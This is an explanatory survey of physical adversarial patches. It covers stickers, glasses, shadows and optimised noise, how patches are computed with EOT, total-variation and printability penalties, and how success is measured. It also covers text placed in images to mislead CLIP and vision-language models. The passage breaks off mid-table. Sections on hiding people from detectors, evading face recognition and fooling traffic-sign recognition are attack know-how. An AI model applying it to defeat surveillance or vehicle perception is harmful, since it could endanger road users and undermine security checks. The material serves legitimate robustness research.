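# Meaningful and meaningless adversarial patches: stickers, glasses and shadows compared with pixel-optimised noise

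## What an adversarial patch is and how its success is measured

An adversarial patch is a visible change to one area of a scene, designed to make an image-recognition system err. It may be a printed square on a table, a sticker on a road sign or decorated spectacle frames. Some patches look like coloured noise. Researchers call a patch meaningful if it passes for an ordinary object, picture or natural effect.

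Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the term in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard image-recognition model, labelled the photograph a banana with 97% confidence. When they added a patch, printed as a sticker, to the table, the model labelled the new photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images, and it worked far less well than the computed patches. They believe the patches work because such a model must give one label to a picture of several things, so training rewards it for picking out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to the model than any real object.

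### What the systems output, and what counts as fooling them

VGG16 is a classifier, a model that takes in an image and returns a probability for every category on a fixed list. The category with the highest probability is its answer. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "toaster", and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

A detector must locate objects as well as classify them. For each object, it returns a box around the object, a confidence score and a category (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). Many detectors, including the widely used YOLO family, also compute an "objectness" score, which estimates whether a box contains any object at all. Software normally discards boxes with low scores. A hiding attack exploits this to make the detector miss an object or person that is present.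 Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, adjusted a patch to minimise the highest objectness score in an aerial photograph of a car, which does not require the detector to mistake the car for something else. An appearing attack does the reverse, making a detector report an object that is not there, such as a road sign.

Face recognition usually starts with a camera and a step that aligns and cleans up the image of the face. A model then turns the face into a feature vector, a long list of numbers. The system compares this vector with those on file and gives the name of the closest match. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers measure their effect on the vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and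 falls as they diverge. Other face recognisers work as classifiers, with one category per enrolled person, and may give no name if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Dodging means making the system fail to identify the wearer correctly. The attacker lowers the score of the wearer's true identity until another identity scores higher or the system finds no match. Impersonation means making the system identify the wearer as a specific other person, so the attacker must raise that person's score above everyone else's. Impersonation is generally harder because any wrong name is enough for dodging.

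### The patch equation

One line of arithmetic describes a patch in an image file:

$$x_{adv} = (1 - A) \odot x + A \odot p$$

Here *x* is the clean image, a grid of pixel values, and *p* is the content of the patch. *A* is the mask, a grid of the same size with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is zero wherever the mask is 1, and the second is zero everywhere else, so the patch replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a pixel with brightness 120 in the clean image and 200 in the patch comes out at 200 if the patch covers it and 120 if not.

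The attacker may choose either *A* or *p*. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) point out in *Adversarial Sticker* that most work before 2021 fixed the mask and computed the content. They instead took a ready-made sticker as *p* and searched for where and at what angle to stick it. (Turning the sticker also turns its picture, so *p* moves with *A*, but nobody redraws it.) Their search adjusts only two numbers, whereas one of Woo and Lee's patches, at 200 by 160 pixels with three colour channels, has 96,000 to adjust.

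### Why physical attacks use visible patches

Research on fooling image models began with changes that people cannot see. The attacker adds a small amount to every pixel and caps the total change so that the image still looks like the original. This works extremely well in an image file. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first let their algorithm alter any pixel of the face in *Accessorize to a Crime*, the 2016 study that introduced adversarial eyeglass frames. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel (standard deviation 0.93).

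They then measured the error that printing and scanning add to a computed pattern. The error averaged 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen times as large as the pattern itself, with a standard deviation of 38.22. Nobody could repaint a human face precisely enough to reproduce the pattern either.

Those two averages strongly suggest that faint changes stop working once printed, but they do not prove that this always happens. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed faintly altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the results through a classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, with no special preparation for the camera. They also defined a "destruction rate" for this kind of test: of the altered images that fooled the model as files, the share that it classifies correctly after printing and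 photographing. However, their conditions favoured the attack. They held the phone roughly straight on to the page in normal indoor light, and software cropped and straightened each picture using markers in the corners. They also allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, well above the 1.7 average on the faces.

More important, the whole scene in that experiment was a sheet of paper. An attacker outdoors cannot alter the sky behind a road sign or the wall behind a face, and so cannot use an attack that requires changing every pixel of the image.

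Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that faint changes made by the standard methods often stop working after a small rotation or a change of light. They developed a method that withstands such changes and used it to 3D-print a turtle whose altered surface colours led a classifier to label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A physical attack therefore doesn't need a separate patch if the attacker can manufacture the object. But the wider the range of views the attack had to survive, the larger the change it needed. A patch takes this trade-off to its extreme by altering a small number of pixels as much as the attacker likes. Brown and colleagues add that many systems run with no person checking each image, and that anyone who notices a patch may take it for art.

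### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can use these to calculate whether making each pixel of the patch lighter or darker would make the wrong answer more likely. Repeating this calculation and adjusting the pixels slightly each time is called gradient descent, and most patches with computed colours are made this way.

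A black-box attack doesn't need this knowledge. One common method is to submit images to the model and observe its answers. The number of these submissions, called queries, matters because a commercial service may charge for, limit or flag them. Wei and colleagues needed an average of 435 queries to place a sticker on a road sign in their digital test, and they relied on the model returning scores along with its answers. If a model returns only an answer, the attacker learns less from each query.

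The other way is to make the patch against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, which is called transfer. Brown and colleagues trained a single patch against four classifiers at once and tested it on a fifth that was not used in training. They also tried a printed patch on another company's phone app and found some transfer, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

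### Preparing for the camera: expectation over transformation

A patch computed for one photograph may fail in the next. The usual remedy is the technique behind the 3D-printed turtle, which Athalye and colleagues named expectation over transformation, or EOT. In place of the score in one image, the attacker maximises the average score over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))\right]$$

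*T* is a collection of changes, such as in rotation, distance and lighting, and *t* is one change drawn from it at random. At every step the computer draws a fresh batch of changes, applies them to the altered image or object *x′*, and adjusts *x′* in the direction that most helps the attack on average across the batch. The original method also subtracts a penalty for how different *x′* looks from the starting object. Brown and colleagues dropped that penalty for their basic patch. They also averaged over random background images and positions, which is why one sticker can work on any table.

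The patch is optimised only for the transformations covered by *T*, so it may not work under others. The survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues lists typical ranges of up to 15 degrees either way for rotation, 0.5 to 1.5 times normal for contrast, and 0.25 to 1.25 times normal for size.

### Digital tests and physical tests

In a digital test, the researcher pastes the patch into an image file, as in the equation. In a physical test, a camera films or photographs a real patch. A researcher can easily run thousands of digital tests, but the patch that does best in them may not do best in a physical test. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In the digital test, the strips did best, cutting the detector's objectness score by 85.51% on average. When the patches were printed and filmed from the air, the roof patch was more effective, which Woo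 and Lee attribute to its staying consistently in view.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured the gap between printed and digital patches in more detail. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each from different positions. For every photograph, they also digitally pasted the patch into a clean image of the same view, warping it to match the perspective. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

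| Distance | Angle from head-on | Photographed patch | Pasted-in patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 |
| under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19 | 59.85 |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89 | 55.60 |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 |
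| all views | all views | 45.26 | 51.72 |

The two methods differ by only six and a half points in the bottom row because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Close up and from the side, the pasted-in patch succeeded in about 60% of images and the real one almost never, because pasting preserves a clear front-facing pattern that a real surface loses when the camera sees it edge-on. Yet at one to three metres, the real patches did best at the steepest angles. A single success rate for a physical attack is therefore hard to interpret without the distances and angles at which it was measured.

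### Counting successes

Attack success rate, which some papers call the fooling rate, is the number of successes divided by the number of tries. Papers differ in what they count as a try and as a success. Wei and colleagues count each test image as a try in their digital experiments and each video frame in their physical ones. For faces, they count a success only if the system still finds a face, still accepts it as a live person, and then gives the wrong name, so covering the whole head does not count.

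Models also make mistakes when no patch is present. To account for this, Wei and colleagues start only from face images that the model recognises correctly. Yuan and Zhang instead subtract the error rate without the patch from the error rate with it, and call the difference "attack gain". If a detector misses a distant sign in 30% of frames when the sign is clean and in 50% when it carries a patch, the success rate is 50% but the attack gain is only 20 percentage points.

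Papers on detectors often report mean average precision, or mAP. For each object category, average precision combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of real objects it finds, across all confidence thresholds. The mAP is the mean over all categories, and a perfect score is 1. The lower the mAP under attack, the stronger the attack. When Wei and colleagues pasted stickers onto images of Chinese road signs, the detector's mAP fell from 0.82 to 0.23, and the fooling rate was 83.5%. Neither figure shows whether the detector missed a sign or mislabelled it.

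Measuring success per frame instead of per encounter causes the largest distortion. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack that fails in every frame of one half of a car's approach to a sign and succeeds in every frame of the other half. Its success rate per frame is 50%. But three of the four car models tested remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. If the attack was meant to hide the sign from one of these cars, its success rate per attempt is 0%, because the car detects the sign during the half in which the attack fails. If it was meant to make a false sign appear, the rate is 100%, because the attack only has to succeed during one half of the approach.

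The gap stays wide with more stretches of road. If an attack has a chance *x* of success in each of *m* independent stretches, a hiding attack succeeds overall with probability *x*<sup>m</sup> and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>m</sup>. For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these are about 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to RP2, a well-known sticker attack on stop signs, and estimated that its white-box success rate fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% per approach. The stickers worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the sign would usually be detected in that stretch.

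The same arithmetic should apply to face recognition, but the effect depends on when the system acts. If a lock opens at the first match, an impersonator gets a new chance with every frame. Dodging a surveillance camera that can identify a passer-by from one good frame is as demanding as hiding a stop sign, because the attack has to work in every frame.

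## What makes a patch meaningful or meaningless

Wei and colleagues call their ready-made stickers "meaningful" and the computed patches that came before them "meaningless and irregular". They object that printers distort the colours of computed patches and that the patterns look unnatural enough to arouse suspicion. A ready-made sticker avoids these two problems for unrelated reasons. The attacker doesn't have to print it, so its colours aren't distorted. If it escapes suspicion, that is because people recognise the picture and are used to seeing stickers. A computer-generated picture of a flower would solve only the second problem, since the attacker would still have to print it.

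### Three properties behind one word

The word "meaningful" covers three properties that can vary independently: whether a person recognises what the patch shows, how much of it the attacker computed, and whether it is ordinary in its setting.

A person may recognise the picture on a patch or the object that carries it. Eyeglass frames with a computed pattern are recognisable as glasses, even if the pattern looks like nothing in particular. A shadow contains no picture, but people recognise it as a shadow.

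Attacks differ in how much the attacker computes. Some attackers compute every pixel, while others compute only a position and an angle. Others compute the outline of a shadow, or the input to an image generator, a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjusted values inside a generator called BigGAN instead of adjusting pixels directly. They also used other networks to score the results, and penalised patches that looked artificial or resembled the category they wanted the target model to report.

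Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, write the attacker's aim in a general form, as a sum to minimise:

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_T\right] + \mathcal{L}_P$$

The task loss, *L<sub>T</sub>*, is high when the system still gets the right answer, and the attacker averages it over many images that carry the patch *p*. The physical loss, *L<sub>P</sub>*, is high when the patch would be hard to print or looks rough and unnatural. Brown and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to disguise their toaster patch as a tie-dye pattern. They also gave it a peace-sign mask, and found that it kept much of its effectiveness. A patch whose pixels are set by a computer can therefore still look like a peace sign to people. People can also design an abstract pattern without optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues describe a purple scarf by a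 team at Hyphen-Labs, covered in glitch-like shapes meant to confuse computer vision.

Whether a patch looks ordinary depends on where it is. A cartoon sticker on a cheek is unremarkable at a children's party but odd at passport control. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the toaster patch as "arguably inconspicuous" but adds that it "does not look like a real object". Both can be true, because an abstract sticker on a cluttered table may not bother anyone. Wei and colleagues support their claim that stickers look ordinary with photographs of them on a face and a road sign, not with a test of viewers.

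A meaningful patch is one that a person sees as an ordinary object, picture or natural effect. A meaningless patch is one whose pixels an attacker set by optimisation and which a person sees as noise or an abstract pattern. Abstract patterns that people designed by hand fit neither definition well. Recognition is the best basis for the definitions because a passer-by can't tell what the attacker computed. Judging a patch by whether it is ordinary for its setting would make the same sticker meaningful at a party and meaningless at an airport.

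### Hard cases

| Patch | Does a person recognise it? | What the attacker computed | Is it ordinary in its setting? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cartoon sticker on a face, placed by search | Yes | Position and angle | At a party, yes; at passport control, no | Meaningful |
| Glasses with computed colours | The glasses, yes; the pattern, no | Colours within the frame | Yes, if they pass for a bold design | Meaningful object, meaningless pattern |
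| Black-and-white blocks on a stop sign | Perhaps, as stickers or graffiti | Position and shade of the blocks | Yes, where vandalism is common | Borderline |
| Generated flower on a shirt | Yes | Input to the generator | Yes | Meaningful |
| Shadow on a road sign | Yes | Shape and position | In sunshine, yes; under cloud, no | Meaningful |
| Noise square on a fashionable T-shirt | No | Every pixel | Yes | Meaningless |
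| Cartoon sticker put on at random | Yes | Nothing | At a party, yes; at passport control, no | Not an adversarial patch |

The glasses and the stop sign are hard to classify because a viewer could judge either the object or the marks on it. Wei and colleagues give the computed marks on road signs an everyday name, "adversarial graffiti". The square on the T-shirt is ordinary but not meaningful, because people may accept it as fashion without recognising anything in it.

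A sticker that someone puts on at random is not an adversarial patch, because nobody chose its appearance or placement to make a model err. It may still cause an error just by hiding part of the face.

### Class features inside noise patches

A patch that is meaningless to a person may be meaningful to a model. The toaster patch produces one chosen answer on photographs of all kinds, which suggests that it contains features the model associates with toasters. If a noise patch only disrupted the model, the wrong answers would be scattered across many categories.

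Casper and colleagues tested the idea more directly by showing patches to the target model without a surrounding photograph. They counted a patch as disguised if the model did not assign it to the attack's target category. The pixel-by-pixel method of Brown and colleagues had the third-lowest share of disguised patches among the seven methods compared, so the model classified its patches as the target more often than those of most other methods. Yet a person looking at the example they print, a patch that makes a classifier label bees as flies, sees only fine-grained patterns and no coherent object. The comparison slightly favours the pixel method's appearance, because all seven methods started from a generated picture and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

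These features are not just a small picture of the target. Casper and colleagues also used shrunken photographs of the target category as patches, and the model's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%. Crops from the centres of such photographs did even worse, at 0.18%. A recognisable picture of the target thus had almost no effect on the model, which agrees with the weak result for the real toaster in Brown and colleagues' control.

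This gap makes it risky to use a model to predict how a patch will look to people. Casper and colleagues estimated how realistic people would find a patch from the confidence with which a second classifier labelled it. But classifiers can confidently label patterns in which people recognise nothing.

### Pasted pictures

A recognisable picture can exploit the same kind of feature as a noise patch. When Casper and colleagues used their generator to make patches that turn "bee" into "fly", the patches contained coloured circles. They guessed that the circles were responsible, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence and the altered one "fly" with 97% confidence.

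A person sees a traffic light in the patch, while the model responds as if the patch were evidence of a fly. The patch is therefore meaningful to both, but in different ways. The attacker used computation to choose the picture, but not to generate its pixels. Researchers first designed such copy-and-paste attacks by hand. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) automated the search and found natural pictures that, when pasted into any image of one category, tend to make the model classify it as another.

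### Written words

With written words, the model can fail because it picks up the same meaning as a person does. OpenAI described this in 2021 for CLIP, a model that picks the closest match to an image from a list of text labels. Some units inside CLIP respond to a concept in any form. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", so dollar signs written across a photograph of a dog led CLIP to label it a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports a simpler case, in which CLIP labelled an apple an iPod because it had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* says the attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

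A written label has this effect only on a model that has learned to connect images with text. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing the name of the object a household robot had to fetch in a simulated home. They report that the robot's standard detector is not susceptible to written labels, so they let CLIP overrule it. The attack then succeeded in 67.8% of 59 test runs, and in some of them the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. They had to choose those 59 from 1,199 because the robot usually failed at the task even without an attack. The result shows that a robot that relies on CLIP can be fooled, but not how often household robots in general would be.

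Newer vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about an image, resist simple labels much better. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word lay next to an object. They asked each model to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, they painted over the word in the note's colour and asked again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 111 models they tested.

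| Model | Blank note | Note with word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 version) | 99.22 | 33.85 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50 | 58.43 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97 | 84.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40 | 84.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 |

Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so CLIP's 34% accuracy means it usually chose the word over the object. The two LLaVA models process images with the same version of CLIP and add a language model. The one with the larger language model made far fewer mistakes. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a stronger language model can partly make up for a vulnerable image component.

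That resistance weakens when attackers choose the words more carefully. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of questions correctly on Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs. Its accuracy was 86.8% on images with text planned to suit the scene, and 54.8% on images with misleading text written by a vision-language model. These figures include questions that the model would have got wrong without an attack, so the text did not cause every error.

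Lu and colleagues also tested the look of the text separately from its meaning. They edited only the area with the inserted text in 600 attacked images. Two vision-language models had answered an average of 88.92% of the questions correctly before the attack and 57.08% after it. Blurring, fading, shrinking or rotating the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 64.64%, recovering about 24% of the loss. Edits that changed or removed the meaning, such as replacing the letters with gibberish, substituting a vaguer word or filling the area with the background colour, raised it to 86.57%, recovering about 93%.

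A second experiment, with 1,810 image-question pairs, showed that relevance to the question matters most. For a question about the colour of a cloth, the name of a colour is relevant and most other words are not. Text that could not answer the question did little harm, whether or not it suited the scene. A word on a sticker may therefore mislead a model on one question without changing its answer to another.

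Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. Dyslexify, a defence for CLIP, switches off the components that pass on information about written text. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this raised one CLIP model's accuracy on attacked images from 37.2% to 64.8%.

*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent test. It used software to rewrite the signs in 5,111 scenes and had 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, guess where each photograph was taken. The models' median error was 282 km with the original signs and 1,347 km with signs pointing to a different place. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of the false location.

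Li and colleagues also made a version of each scene with the text removed. Compared with that version, text that suited the real location cut the average error by 379 km, unrelated text raised it by 959 km, and text that conflicted with the location raised it by 1,577 km. The models were therefore using what the text meant, and this usually helped them, since all 20 did better with the original signs than with blank ones. But unrelated text also increased the error, so a word can make the guess worse without naming a false location. Li and colleagues told the models to give coordinates without reasoning step by step, which may have made them less likely to notice conflicting text.

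### The covering objection

A sceptic could argue that the picture on a sticker is irrelevant. A sticker on a cheek hides skin, and the model may misidentify the face simply because part of it is covered. If so, a plain square would work just as well, and "meaningful" would describe how the patch looks but not why it works. An attacker might not care about the cause as long as the patch fools the model. But it matters to anyone trying to fix the model, because training it on partly hidden faces would help only if hiding were the problem.

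Hiding part of the scene is a poor explanation for why computed patches work. If it were enough, the picture of a real toaster would have worked as well as a computed patch of the same size. It also doesn't explain the effect of written labels, because models still answered almost every question correctly when Westerhoff and colleagues used blank notes that hid the same area as the notes with words.

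Cartoon stickers on faces are harder to judge. Wei and colleagues kept their stickers off the eyes and mouth, so the attack did not work by hiding those features, but cheeks and foreheads also help to identify a person. Some of their results suggest that the picture on the sticker matters. Against one face-recognition model, dodging succeeded on 63% of faces with one sticker and 76% with another, and they noticed that colourful stickers and those with facial features did better. However, the stickers had different outlines, so they may also have hidden different amounts of skin.

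Covering could also explain the successful impersonations, because Wei and colleagues chose as the target whichever person the model already ranked second. Anything that lowers the true identity's score far enough can move that person into first place. Impersonation would normally be stronger evidence, because hiding skin should not make a model identify a face as one chosen person.

Wei and colleagues' search for a good sticker position typically used several hundred queries per face, so a high success rate after searching does not show that stickers often fool the model. Suppose that only 1% of positions on a certain face fool it. An attacker who tries 300 random positions would still find at least one that works with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

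Two controls would answer the objection. Putting the same sticker in random permitted positions would show how much the search contributes. Replacing the sticker with a plain patch of the same size and shape would show how much the picture contributes. The plain patch would need its own search with the same number of queries, because a position chosen for the sticker would favour it.

Wei and colleagues report neither control, although they collected most of the data needed for the first. They tried one sticker in every permitted position on 1,000 faces from each of two collections and found that the successful positions cluster in one or a few regions of the face. They describe this clustering but don't report the share of positions that succeeded, which would be the success rate of random placement.

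## Noise patches made by optimising pixels

Unlike the sticker experiments, research on computed patches commonly includes a control patch of the same size, filled with random colours. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) used this control to test a patch that hides people from a detector. In the digital test, a square of random colours hid 13% of the people, while an optimised square hid 74%. Both squares covered the same part of each person, so the difference must come from their pixel colours.

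### From random colours to a patch

Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector. They first ran it on photographs of pedestrians to find where the people were. Their program then filled a square with random colours and pasted it over the middle of each person. Before each pasting, it turned the square by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and altered its brightness and contrast, in the manner of EOT. The detector processed a batch of these photographs, and the program computed the loss, a number that falls as the attack improves:

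$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

In the most effective version, *L<sub>obj</sub>* is the highest objectness score in the photograph. *L<sub>nps</sub>* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and *L<sub>tv</sub>* penalises speckle. Thys and colleagues chose the weights α and β by experiment.

The program then improves the patch by gradient descent. It works backwards from the loss, through the detector and the pasting step, to calculate a gradient for each red, green and blue value in the patch. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The program moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss and keeps the detector's weights fixed. It then pastes the altered patch into the next batch of photographs and repeats the cycle.

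The optimisation changes pixels in small steps. In *AdvHat*, a study of stickers on hats, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) changed pixel values by 5 brightness levels out of 255 at each step and reduced this to 1 when progress stalled.

Brown and colleagues used a similar cycle for the toaster patch, but they raised the probability of "toaster" instead of lowering an objectness score. They optimised the sticker in the banana photograph against five classifiers at once, including VGG16, the model used in that demonstration. VGG16's 99% confidence in "toaster" is therefore a white-box result.

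### Why the result looks like noise

The loss depends only on the detector's output and the two penalties, not on whether a person would recognise anything in the patch. If an abstract pattern lowers the objectness score slightly more than a picture of a flower does, the abstract pattern has the lower loss.

The program starts from random colours and adjusts tens of thousands of colour values, each by its own gradient, until the attack stops improving. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to colour a square form a recognisable picture, so the final patch is unlikely to look like one.

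A familiar shape can still appear if it helps the attack. One of the patches by Thys and colleagues came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. YOLOv2 had been trained to detect teddy bears, and that label seemed to overpower the label "person". Thys and colleagues point out that such a patch is less likely to work on a detector without a teddy-bear category.

An attacker who wants a patch to look like a particular picture has to constrain the optimisation. The disguised toaster patch looks like a peace sign only because Brown and colleagues supplied the outline as a mask, which the optimisation could not change. They also describe a stricter method that limits how far any pixel can differ from a chosen starting picture.

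### Total variation

The speckle penalty is called total variation, or TV. Sharif and colleagues used it for their eyeglass frames in 2016, because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels and because natural images tend to be smooth. For a patch *p*, it is

$$TV(p) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d_{\text{below}}^2 + d_{\text{right}}^2}$$

where *d<sub>below</sub>* is the difference in value between a pixel and its neighbour below, and *d<sub>right</sub>* is the difference between the pixel and its neighbour to the right. Take two grids of nine pixels, in which 0 is black and 1 is white:

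$$\text{checkerboard} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{ramp} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the checkerboard, four pixels have neighbours both below and to the right. Each differs from both neighbours by 1, so it contributes √2, or about 1.41. Four more pixels, along the bottom and right edges, have only one of these neighbours and contribute 1 each. The bottom-right corner has neither and contributes nothing, so the total is about 9.66. In the ramp, pixels in the same column are equal, so each of the six pixels with a neighbour to the right contributes 0.5, and the total is 3.

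A grid with two black columns and one white column also scores 3, because one jump of 1 adds as much as two steps of 0.5. A blank square scores 0. Total variation therefore penalises speckle heavily but a clean edge between two flat areas only lightly. The penalty pushes patches towards blobs of colour, which are easier to print and film than speckle but no more likely to form a picture.

Fine speckle in a patch is useless when the camera is far away. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, consider a patch that is 256 pixels and two metres across, seen by a drone camera at 5.6 cm of ground per image pixel. The patch spans about 36 pixels in the photograph. Each of these averages a block of about seven by seven patch pixels, so a fine checkerboard would come out grey. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using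 Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that some defences clean an image before a detector processes it, which also favours coarse, smooth patterns.

The weight of the penalty strongly affects how well a patch works. Woo and Lee varied it for strips laid around a car in aerial photographs. In a digital test, the strips cut the detector's objectness score by 33% with no penalty, 81% at a weight of 1 and 47% at a weight of 40. The penalty probably helped, even though nothing was printed, because patches made without it relied on fine detail that worked only on the training images. At a weight of 40 the strips were almost a single colour, but they still did better than random noise, which cut the score by 21%.

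### The non-printability score

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that a screen can show. The non-printability score, or NPS, penalises the rest. In the version that Thys and colleagues used, it is

$$NPS(p) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \; \min_{c \in C} |p_{\text{pixel}} - c|$$

where *C* is a set of printable colours. Each pixel adds its distance from the nearest printable colour, so a pixel that the printer can match exactly adds nothing. The original version by Sharif and colleagues multiplies a pixel's distances from all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest. To build the set, they printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30.

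The evidence that the non-printability score (NPS) strengthens attacks is weak. Komkov and Petiushko dropped it because it made no difference in their experiments. Yuan and Zhang found that NPS and total variation mainly affected how printable and smooth a patch was, whereas optimising over realistic changes of view made the patch work from a wider range of positions.

Shrestha and colleagues ran the most careful test. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which colours their printer could produce. They then optimised one patch with the measured colours and another with an evenly spaced set of digital colours, keeping all 17 other recorded settings the same. The targets included segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel of an image.

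In simulation, limiting the patch to printable colours made the attack stronger on three of six ordinary segmentation models. It made the attack weaker on a seventh, which takes its categories from a text prompt, and on two of four detectors. Shrestha and colleagues used eleven further patches to rule out their suspicion that printable colours behave differently because they are duller. Palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and saturation produced net success rates from 0.035 to 0.136, depending only on their hues.

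### Hiding a person from a detector

Thys and colleagues compared three scores that an attacker could minimise. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv2 still detected in their digital test. The figure without a patch is 100% by definition, because they counted the detector's own results on clean photographs as correct.

| Patch | People detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random colours | 87.14 |
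| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.58 |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.31 |
| Optimised to lower the objectness score | 26.46 |

The choice of score mattered more than the decision to optimise. A patch optimised to lower the "person" score hid only about ten percentage points more people than a patch of random colours did. During optimisation, the program always centred the patch on the person, and most failures of the best patch occurred when it was off-centre.

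Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked "quite well" if held in the right position, but gave no success rate.

Shrestha and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which parts of an image support a given category, on vehicles with a computed patch on the roof. The patch suppressed the evidence for a vehicle underneath it and did not draw the model's response towards itself. Brown and colleagues' theory that a patch works by being the most salient thing in the picture may therefore not apply to attacks of this kind.

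### Two attacks on ArcFace

In 2019, two groups with members at Huawei's research centre in Moscow tested printed patches on ArcFace, then one of the best public face-recognition models. Komkov and Petiushko put a rectangular colour sticker on the front of a hat to stop the model from recognising the wearer, which is called dodging. A flat sticker bends on a hat, so their program curved and tilted the sticker's image before pasting it into each photograph. They made a separate sticker for each of ten people, aged 5 to 36.

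Komkov and Petiushko photographed each person in the hat with and without the sticker and measured the cosine similarity of each photograph to a reference photograph. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5. With the sticker on, the similarity stayed above 0.2 for only one of the ten people. The paper cites recognition thresholds for ArcFace of 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator accepts, so ArcFace would have failed to match the other nine even at the lowest threshold.

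The comparison largely answers the objection that the sticker works just by covering the face, because the hat was in both photographs and the sticker covered the hat rather than more skin. A blank sticker might still have had some effect. Komkov and Petiushko photographed people wearing one to work out how it bent, but did not use those photographs as a control.

In a test on four people, the stickers also worked with the head tilted or turned and in different lighting, though less strongly. They still reduced similarity on other face-recognition models, but by less than on ArcFace.

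Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, attempted the harder task of impersonation. They made the patches in shades of grey, because printing and photographing had changed the colours too much, and tried them on glasses, the forehead and the nose. The nose patch worked only in digital tests. The table shows the average similarity to the wearer and to the target for the glasses and forehead patches. Before the attack, similarity to the wearer was 0.65 to 0.70 and similarity to the target was below 0.30.

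| Patch | Test | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Pasted into the training photographs | 0.041 | 0.648 |
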